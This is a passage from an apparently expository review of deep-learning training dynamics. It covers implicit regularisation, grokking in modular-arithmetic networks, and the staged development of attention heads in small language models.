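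Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from two networks with 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy. One had been trained with full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had memorised random labels before training on the true ones, and its test accuracy was 48%. They then continued training with SGD, flipping each label with a probability of 20% every time they used it.

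Both networks moved to flatter solutions. The first reached the test accuracy of a network trained by ordinary SGD from random weights, and the second came within 1% of it. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a great deal after fitting its training data. Memorising random labels early in training did little lasting harm.

The experiment doesn't establish that lower curvature caused the improvement. Test accuracy and total curvature were strongly correlated, but the random flips also raised the loss and created a large new gradient. The theory relies on noise that persists at the solution. Ordinary SGD gets its noise from differences between the examples' gradients, which disappear when every example has a loss of exactly zero. Damian and colleagues therefore expect ordinary SGD to stay where it is after a perfect fit. Blanc and colleagues suggest that it might still drift if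 the data are difficult enough to keep the individual steps large for a long time.

In Damian and colleagues' theory, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch strengthens regularisation. For more general kinds of noise, training may not reduce any fixed quantity, and they constructed an example in which ordinary SGD keeps cycling.

### Regularisation while the loss is still falling

If the learning rate η is large enough, the weights can move towards lower curvature even without noise. On a loss with constant curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.09 and S = 20, the factor is −0.8, so the weights swing from one side of the minimum to the other but get closer to it. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the swings grow. The swings grow whenever S is greater than 2/η.

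Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while training networks by gradient descent on the full training set, which avoids noise from sampling batches. Sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or slightly above that threshold. The training loss went up and down from step to step but fell overall. They called this regime the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

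In the two-weight model, gradient descent with η = 0.2 cannot settle at (4, 0.25), where the curvature is 16, above the threshold of 10. A small misfit there changes sign and grows by a factor of about 2.2 at each step. The weights can settle only at a solution where u² + v² is less than 10.

Real networks usually avoid diverging because the swings themselves reduce sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give an explanation that they credit to earlier work by Damian and co-authors. Suppose that the weights are swinging by a distance x in the steepest direction, first to one side of their average position and then to the other. Averaged over the two sides, the gradient is approximately

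(gradient of the loss) + ½x² · (gradient of the sharpness).

A step against this gradient reduces both the loss and the sharpness, and larger swings make it reduce the sharpness more. When sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink, and sharpness can rise again. The drift under label noise has a similar cause, but there random labels cause the movement instead of steps that are too long.

However, implicit regularisation can begin before a network fits its training data perfectly. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01 on part of CIFAR-10 reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900, and the loss continued to fall for the rest of training. The learning rate was already limiting which solutions the network could reach while it was still fitting its data.

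Regularisation may seem to come late in the drift theories partly because theorists can analyse only some cases. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that existing formulas for the average path of SGD apply only in limiting cases, such as very small learning rates, and only when the loss is already near zero. Their own method, which they call a central flow, replaces the oscillating path with a smooth one and works throughout training, but so far only for full-batch training. They derived it informally, and its predictions were accurate on the range of networks they tested.

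With SGD, sharpness doesn't settle at one value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. The rise in sharpness is still unexplained. The 2021 paper doesn't claim that less sharp solutions generalise better, so the edge of stability is evidence only about which solutions training can reach.

Sharpness can also fall late in training simply because the network becomes more confident. In Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments with cross-entropy, sharpness usually dropped near the end, when the margins had grown, but a related measure of how sensitive the outputs were to the weights kept rising. For two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This product falls from 0.25 when p = 0.5 to about 0.01 when p = 0.99. A late fall in sharpness is therefore weak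 evidence that the network has found a simpler solution.

### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed instead, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, that networks discard information about their inputs late in training. They described each hidden layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both quantities rise during a fast fitting phase, and then information about the input falls during a slower compression phase while information about the label stays roughly constant.

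But mutual information is hard to define usefully for an ordinary network. As long as a layer's activations differ, even slightly, for each of n equally likely training inputs, they identify the input exactly, and the mutual information stays at log₂ n bits however training changes them. Researchers can get a number that varies by grouping similar activations into bins, but the result then depends on the bins and on the shape of the activation function.

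For example, suppose a neuron outputs tanh(wx), which levels off at 1 for large inputs, and its outputs are grouped into bins of width 0.1. With w = 0.3, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce outputs of about 0.29, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.83, which fall into four different bins and give 2 bits of information. With w = 3, all four outputs are above 0.99 and share a bin, which gives 0 bits. With the same weight, a ReLU neuron, which passes positive values through unchanged, would output 3, 6, 9 and 12 and keep both bits. The tanh neuron appears to have compressed its input only because its weight grew.

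Saxe and co-authors challenged the information bottleneck theory in a 2018 reply, *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They found a compression phase mainly with activation functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, and not with ReLU. They also reported networks that generalised without compressing. Later studies tried other ways of estimating mutual information, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reviews many of them.

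De Mello Koch and Ghosh revived the idea in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) and connected it with grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. They trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on combining rearrangements of five objects. In the division task, training error reached almost zero after about 5,000 steps, but the network didn't generalise well until about 100,000. Information about the input peaked around when the network finished fitting the training data, then fell as test accuracy improved. In the rearrangement task, the peak came at around 100,000 steps, when test accuracy began to rise.

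They argue that grokking, compression and double descent, in which test error falls for a second time, all reflect the same change from fitting the data to forgetting irrelevant details. The agreement with double descent is weak evidence, because test accuracy and test error in the same run naturally improve at about the same time. The fall in mutual information is more interesting. Their networks used GELU, an activation function that levels off only for negative inputs, so the tanh objection doesn't apply directly. But they don't report how they estimated the mutual information, which was the main point of dispute, and they don't cite the 2018 reply.

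The general claim that deep networks first fit the data and then learn to generalise conflicts with experiments on noisy labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's network, for example, did best on new digits long before it had fitted the wrong labels. A late compression phase may help on small, exact tasks such as modular division, but there is little evidence that image classifiers need one to generalise.

### Neural collapse in the last layer

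In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a late change called neural collapse, which is much easier to measure because it concerns the activations directly. They trained image classifiers well past zero training error and examined the last hidden layer. The activations for training examples in the same class converged towards their average. The class averages became equally far apart, and the output weights lined up with those averages.

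With ten classes, the average feature vectors of any two classes, measured from the common centre of all ten, end up about 96 degrees apart (the cosine of the angle is −1/9). Ten directions cannot all be further apart from one another than this, so one might expect neural collapse if a growing margin shaped the features as well as the output weights.

Neural collapse is compression in a fairly literal sense. If every training photograph in a class produced the same activations in the last hidden layer, those activations would contain information only about the class, which is log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes. This applies to the training examples, which the network groups by the labels it has fitted. If it had fitted a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a truck, it would presumably move that photograph's activations towards those of the trucks.

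This late change may be consistent with Raghu and colleagues' finding that the layers nearest the output settle early. Their similarity score compares the main directions of variation, and in the last layers these directions may already separate the classes early in training. The spread within each class could then keep shrinking without changing those directions much.

### Does any of this belong to a component?

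Neural collapse is the easiest change to locate, because researchers define it in terms of the last hidden layer and the output weights. Margin growth is also easiest to find there. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to the last layer if the features it receives have stopped changing and make the classes linearly separable.

Other layers can increase the margin too. Soudry and colleagues proved the same result for a ReLU network in which any single layer trains while the rest stay fixed, provided that the loss goes to zero and the neurons eventually stop switching on and off.

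The drift towards flatter solutions is harder to assign to a single layer. In the two-weight model, u shrinks from 4 to 1 while v grows from 0.25 to 1, and their product stays at about 1. If v were fixed, only one value of u would fit the data, so there would be no flatter solution to move to. Blanc and colleagues likewise found that the effect disappears in ReLU networks with only one layer of trainable weights. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also found that compression began at the same time in both layers they measured.

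At the edge of stability, the limit on sharpness comes from the learning rate, although the swings have a direction in weight space, which counts as a component in the broad sense. Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2021 by training a network with a sharpness threshold of 200, then cutting the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the threshold to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new threshold. The cut itself did not change the weights, so the limit could not have been stored in them.

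Damian and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. When they added fresh label noise, a network that should not move under ordinary SGD moved to a much better solution. Experimenters can study this kind of regularisation by starting several runs from one checkpoint and varying the learning rate or the noise.

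## Networks trained on arithmetic, where the parts can be read

It is easier to tell what a network has learned when it is trained on arithmetic, because the experimenter knows the exact rule, can test the network on every possible question, and can sometimes work out how the trained weights apply the rule. With a classifier trained to recognise cats, nobody can list in advance the features it should use, so it is hard to tell which weights encode real features of cats and which encode accidents of the training data.

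### Addition on a clock

The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With 113 positions instead of 12, 100 + 20 is 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to choose one of 113 answers. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a network can memorise the training questions as a table, but the table doesn't help it answer the rest.

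*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report the effect it is named after. Some small networks trained on tasks like this went from guessing to perfect accuracy on held-out questions long after they had fit the training questions.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers. It was a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the questions.

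The network turns each number into waves. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, a table of weights that gives each number its own vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which place a and b on a circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c the score

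cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The same calculation works for sums above 112, because moving 113 places is exactly k full turns around the circle.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

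Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

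Some other architectures learn similar solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that generates a picture of the answer. But according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention can learn algorithms that don't rely on these identities.

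### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through the checkpoints and measured how much the network relied on them, using two losses. The restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the network learns the rule. The excluded loss is the training loss when those five frequencies are removed from the outputs. A memorised table is spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects it. The excluded loss therefore measures how well the network could answer the training questions from memory alone.

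Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch was one step. The two measures, which the team called progress measures, divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

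During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely move, but the network gradually replaces its memorised answers with the rule. Test accuracy stays low because the memorised answers still add noise to the outputs on new questions, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. Test accuracy rises suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. Using test accuracy to date when the network learned the rule would therefore give a date thousands of steps too late.

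Weight decay is an explicit penalty, so cleanup in this network is not implicit regularisation. The measures depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, and the team could not use the measures to predict when the test loss would drop.

### The circle in the embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had already seen part of this structure in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). They trained a transformer on addition with 53 positions and plotted the embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation. In the published snapshots, the network at 1,000 steps answered every training question correctly but only 10% of the held-out ones, and the plot showed no pattern. At 20,000 steps, it answered every question in both sets correctly, and the embeddings formed a circle.

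When the team plotted the untrained embeddings along the directions that were largest at the end of training, some of the structure seen after training was already there. The progress measures also suggest that it grew gradually. The snapshots seem to show the network fitting predictions first and learning representations much later, but a plot of the two largest directions can miss a weak structure.

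Liu and colleagues also studied a simpler model that makes the link between features and predictions easy to see. It adds the vectors for the two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. Suppose the task is ordinary addition, and the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8 must then also output 14 for 5 + 9, even if 5 + 9 was not in the training data.

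In one study, the embeddings and the decoder had separate learning rates. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the model memorised the training answers. When the embeddings learned moderately faster than the decoder, the model generalised without the long delay known as grokking. In a transformer, strong dropout in the decoder also eliminated grokking, cutting the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps. The task alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network forms its features before or after it fits the training answers.

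### Sorting the neurons

These networks had only correct answers to memorise. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, added wrong ones, and their experiment comes closest to directly testing the whole claim. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 questions in addition with 97 positions, after replacing 35% of the training answers (about 1,650 of 4,700) with random ones.

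The neurons square their input, which makes the algorithm simple enough to write down. Each neuron that follows the rule adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency. Let A and B be the angles of the two waves. Squaring their sum gives

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) contains the sum a + b. The neuron's output weights form a third wave of the same frequency, whose starting point matches this term's. The other terms have different starting points in different neurons, so they mostly cancel out when the network adds up the outputs of many neurons.

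Doshi and colleagues could therefore recognise a neuron that follows the rule by how few frequencies its weights contain. They split each of its three sets of weights (from a, from b and to the answers) into frequency components and calculated

concentration = (sum of the components' fourth powers) / (sum of their squares)².

A set of weights scores 1 if it has a single component, 0.5 if it is split equally between two, and about 0.01 if it is spread evenly over all 97. The neuron's score is the average over its three sets. Physicists call this measure the inverse participation ratio.

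Without weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers, and nearly 100% on new questions. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. The team then removed neurons one at a time, starting from either end:

| Removed first | Wrong training answers | Correct training answers | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
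| Lowest scores | Accuracy falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Highest scores | Stays high | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Accuracy on the wrong answers is the fraction of them that the network memorised. As the low-scoring neurons were removed, overall training accuracy levelled off at about 65%, the share of training answers that were correct. This is good evidence that the two abilities are divided between groups of neurons, because removing one group mostly destroyed one ability. The second row also suggests that the network used the rule for the correct training answers and memorised mainly the wrong ones.

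The division is between neurons, not layers, since every hidden neuron has weights in both layers. A neuron that follows the rule has input weights that form a feature and output weights that use it, all sharing one frequency, so the division doesn't separate representation learning from prediction fitting.

With only 500 neurons, the unwanted terms from the squaring don't cancel completely. Without weight decay, the low-scoring neurons help to cancel the remainder, so even in this network, a neuron that memorises may also help the network apply the rule. The test loss went up and down as the team removed these neurons, but accuracy doesn't reveal this effect because it depends only on which answer scores highest.

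### How regularisation changes the division

Weight decay changed both the predictions and the mixture of neurons:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new questions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Two groups |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Nearly 100% | More with high scores |
| 15 | About 65% | Nearly 100% | Almost all with high scores |
| 20 | Guessing | Guessing | Weights close to zero |

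At a setting of 15, the network gave the correct answers to questions whose training examples had wrong answers. At 20, it first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank.

The wrong answers can remain in the weights even when the network doesn't output them. In the network with a weight decay of 5, removing the high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on the wrong answers, presumably because the rule no longer interfered with the neurons that had memorised them.

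Dropout also shifted the neurons towards high scores. A wide network has several neurons for each frequency, so it can lose a few and still apply the rule, but a memorised answer is less likely to survive such losses. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations across a batch and then multiplies them by a learned weight, left the low-scoring neurons in place. The network learned smaller weights for them, so they had less influence on the output.

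Training on smaller batches had a similar effect on predictions, even without these techniques. This effect is implicit regularisation, because it comes from the randomness of the batches.

With regularisation, training had a further stage, in which the network unlearned the wrong answers after reaching high accuracy on both the training set and new questions. Training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about the share of training answers that were correct, while accuracy on new questions stayed high. This network had memorised the wrong answers early, whereas the image classifiers trained on wrong labels learned those labels last, after the shared patterns.

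### Why memorisation comes first

The difference probably comes largely from the task. A digit's shape gives some information about its class from the start. In modular addition, each value of a occurs with every answer exactly once in the full table, so neither a nor b alone helps predict the answer. A linear network could therefore learn only accidental correlations in the training sample. To learn the rule, a network has to combine features of both numbers.

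There are two main accounts of what happens next. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the switch to weight decay. They suppose the network contains two circuits (internal mechanisms that compute an answer), one that memorises and one that applies the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large outputs with smaller weights. Cross-entropy rewards large outputs and weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

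Memorisation should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because each extra question needs another entry in the table, while the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues tested this by comparing networks trained on random answers, which could only memorise, with networks that had learned the rule. To produce outputs of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the networks that had learned the rule did not.

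There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorisation is more efficient. The team took a network that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training it on a small subset of the same questions. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the other questions fell almost to zero, and this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The team had predicted both results. In 200 other runs near the critical size, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, as if the two circuits were about equally efficient.

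This is strong evidence about which solution the network ends up using, but it doesn't explain why the rule takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues list that as an open question, and in their simulation they made the rule slow to learn by choosing its starting weights. One plausible reason is that the embeddings, neurons and output weights must all use the same frequencies before any of them is much use. The linear network in Saxe and colleagues' theory starts slowly for a similar reason.

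The other account is about features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the network first fits the training answers with the features it happened to start with. Its outputs are then approximately

starting output + (starting gradient) · (change in weights),

as in the neural tangent kernel theory. This is called lazy training. If the starting features suit the task badly, the fit doesn't generalise, and test accuracy improves only when the features change later.

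In their main test, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the answers, so the features hardly change. With a small one, the weights have to move further, and the features change early. Reducing the constant to 0.15 eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also found grokking in a two-layer network on addition with 23 positions, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The weights grew throughout, so shrinking weights can't have caused the network to generalise.

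That result rules out weight decay as a general explanation, though it may still be essential in some networks. Nanda and colleagues' transformers didn't grok without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that implicit regularisation may have the same effect when there is no weight decay. Kumar and colleagues don't predict how much data or time the change needs.

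More recent work has brought the two accounts closer. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as quickly approaching the fixed-feature solution, then slowly drifting to a better one, and says weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still considers the causal role of weight size unclear.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how weight decay and the gradient of the training loss act together. After the network has memorised its training set, the strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. Weight decay then dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%. By this account, the rule for modular addition and the memorised material start out in the same neurons and are separated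 by frequency, which is a direction in weight space. Neurons devoted to memorisation may survive mainly when the training set contains wrong answers that the rule can't fit.

### Why the division may depend on the task

Small changes to the task or the amount of training data make the phases less distinct. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the networks trained on only 20% of the questions in addition with 97 positions, because with larger shares they generalise without the usual delay. Nanda and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test loss disappeared with enough data. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became weaker when the networks had to add three, four or five numbers instead of two.

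Modular addition is also unusual because it has only two kinds of solution, a table that covers only the training questions and a rule that covers every question. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation depends on the absence of anything in between. They expect a language model to have many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which differ widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. Photographs also have intermediate cases. A classifier with only one hairless cat in its training set learns something from it that is neither a rule for all cats nor useless noise, so it isn't clear which group of neurons that would belong to.

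Even on arithmetic, the sorting worked less well when Doshi and colleagues changed the network or the loss function. In a network with three layers of weights and batch normalisation, the low-scoring neurons near the input kept their influence, and the network never unlearned the wrong answers. When they trained with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, only a narrow range of weight decay removed the wrong answers without harming the learned rule.

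They also trained a network on MNIST digits with wrong labels. Weight decay again made the network ignore the wrong labels and improved its accuracy on new digits. But they could not sort its neurons, because a feature that helps recognise a handwritten 3 has no known frequency to look for.

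## Language models followed through pre-training

Researchers can measure how a language model changes between checkpoints during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They can do this even though nobody can list in advance the features the model needs, any more than they can list those of a handwritten 3.

### Attention heads and text seen once

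A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, and each layer adds a correction to every vector. To bring information to a position, an attention head gives that position and all earlier ones a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and computes

correction = Σₛ (weight on position s) · V · (vector at position s),

where V is a matrix that belongs to the head. The weight on a position is proportional to e^score, so a score that is higher by 3 means about 20 times the weight. The scores determine where the head reads from, and V determines what it copies. Most transformers also have MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process each position separately.

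Image classifiers in the earlier experiments saw the same photographs dozens or hundreds of times. A language model sees most of its text about once, so its training loss mostly measures how well it predicts text that is new to it. It also couldn't store all of its training text. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on random binary sequences, which can only be memorized, and found that the models stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per weight. Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models released with many checkpoints and the training data, has about a billion weights. It trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step for more than 130,000 steps, or over 270 billion tokens. At 1 bit per weight, it could store about one bit for every 270 tokens.

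A language model never fits its pre-training data completely, so theories about what happens after the loss reaches zero, such as the slow drift towards flatter solutions, don't apply directly. Researchers also can't tell when memorisation happens by watching training and test accuracy separate. But some passages recur many times in the data, and the model can learn those word for word.

### The local learning coefficient

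In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages of training using the local learning coefficient, a measure that requires no prior knowledge of what the model is learning. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights make the same predictions.

Start from weights at a minimum of the loss, and take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Call the volume of this region V(ε). As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

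V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, and c and m are constants that depend on the shape of the loss. In simple cases m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ.

For a single weight w with loss w², the values within the tolerance lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss depends on d weights and curves like w² in each, λ is d/2. The coefficient is therefore a rough count of the weights that must be set precisely, and researchers also use it to measure the model's complexity.

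The local learning coefficient differs from curvature. In the two-weight model with the loss ½(uv − 1)², the loss curves more sharply at the solution (4, 0.25) than at (1, 1), but the coefficient is 1/2 at both points because only one independent direction affects the loss near each. The difference in curvature affects only the constant c.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly for millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead used a sampler that starts at a checkpoint and takes small gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. The estimate is

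λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the loss, rather than the noise, guides the sampler. If the weights can move in many directions without harm, the sampler wanders without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. For the loss w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ) if one ignores the penalty, which gives the correct value of 1/2.

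The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

n · loss + λ · ln n.

Suppose that one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. A Bayesian learner switches to the first region quite suddenly once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, and Hoogland and colleagues say that the general connection between the two remains to be understood. They used the theory only to justify placing the stage boundaries at the points where the estimated coefficient briefly levels off.

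Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is probably not at one. The estimates were stable when the penalty was strong enough, but they may still have been inaccurate.

### From word pairs to induction heads

Their language model had about 3 million weights in two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLP layers. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and found five stages:

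| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No clear change found |

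Induction heads, which Olsson and co-authors described in 2022, continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor", and "Ms" appears again a page later. A previous-token head in the first layer has already recorded in the vector for "Okafor" that "Ms" came before it. At the second "Ms", an induction head in the next layer finds the position with that record and copies its token, so the model predicts "Okafor". This works even if the name never appeared in the training data. The induction head has nothing to search for until a previous-token head supplies this record, so both heads are needed.

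The team checked these descriptions with separate measurements. Around the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were close to the best possible from the current token alone. In the second stage, removing the weights that encode position began to raise the loss, as one would expect if the model had started to use longer phrases. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads also began to write to and read from the same directions during this stage, thousands of steps before an induction mechanism was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. As with modular addition, dating the mechanism from the model's performance would place it too late.

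In the third stage, the estimated coefficient fell slightly along with the loss, so the model seems to have become simpler as it improved. This happened early in training, before the induction heads had formed. Hoogland and colleagues saw a larger fall in a second transformer, which had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Its coefficient rose by about 170 and then fell by about 56. During the fall, the model improved on typical problems but got worse on problems with unusually large inputs, so a simpler model does not always generalize better.

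The stages are real in the sense that independent measurements change at about the same times, and the team found similar boundaries when they repeated the training from other random starts. But this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the shape of the loss causes a model to develop in stages. The team may also have missed changes that their measurements couldn't detect.

### Heads that change roles

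The same method can measure one head at a time. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of two-layer model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They let the sampler move only one head's weights and held the others fixed, so each head had its own coefficient.

The curves for the 16 heads were similar at first and then diverged. The team grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the head types they had identified separately from attention patterns and ablations. These types included previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that attended to the current token, and "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with other tokens in between.

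In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients, while the induction heads and a head that helped match brackets had lower ones. This is reasonable, because induction heads can handle every repeated pattern with one short rule, whereas multigram heads have to store each common phrase separately.

The team also measured the loss on different kinds of text. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on the Pile, but one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other on computer code. The team predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the most affected predictions often involved punctuation and special characters, while removing the other head did more harm to predictions on ordinary prose.

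Several heads had changed roles by the end of training. At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple phrases. One first-layer head helped to predict one set of phrases at that step, but by the end of training, removing it mainly affected the prediction of closing brackets, which a second-layer head also specialised in. That second-layer head had come to depend on the first-layer multigram heads when quotation marks were nested inside the brackets. The team concluded that first-layer heads forget some simple phrases as they start supplying information to the second layer.

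This is a problem for any simple version of the location claim. A head may have a distinct role, but only during a particular period of training. Finding an induction head in a finished model doesn't mean that training had been shaping its weights for induction all along.

Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate either, although they expect the ranking of the heads to be correct. Their ablations are important because they confirm the differences between heads without relying on the coefficient.

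### Why heads specialise one after another

The heads in a layer start with small random weights and are interchangeable in the calculation, so they receive similar gradients at first. It isn't obvious why they should ever learn different things. Two papers from 2026 suggest an answer for artificial tasks.

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on sequences in which each new token depended on the previous 12. They divided those 12 positions into three groups of four, each with a different amount of influence on the new token. All three heads first attended to the most influential group. Later, one head moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group.

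The most influential group accounts for most of the early error, so all the heads learn from it. Once the heads have jointly fitted that group, most of the remaining error comes from the second. Small differences between the heads then grow until one head moves away from the first group, and the others increase their contributions to replace its share. When the team started all the attention weights at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first group. When the three groups had equal influence, the model learned one group first and then the other two at the same time.

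The team also trained models limited to the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, then the 12-token model. For each range of context, the full model must therefore have learned which tokens were relevant and how to use them at roughly the same time. As in the linear network, it learned patterns in order of strength, with representation learning and prediction fitting happening together for each one.

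With less training data, the model completed fewer stages before its performance on new data peaked. A model stopped at that point uses only the strongest patterns, which is a form of implicit regularisation.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a list of noisy vectors, one of which also contains a signal that the attention heads have to find. The signal varies from input to input around some average. All the heads quickly align with the average, in a time that doesn't depend on D, the number of values in each vector. They begin to specialise in the variations only after a time proportional to ln D.

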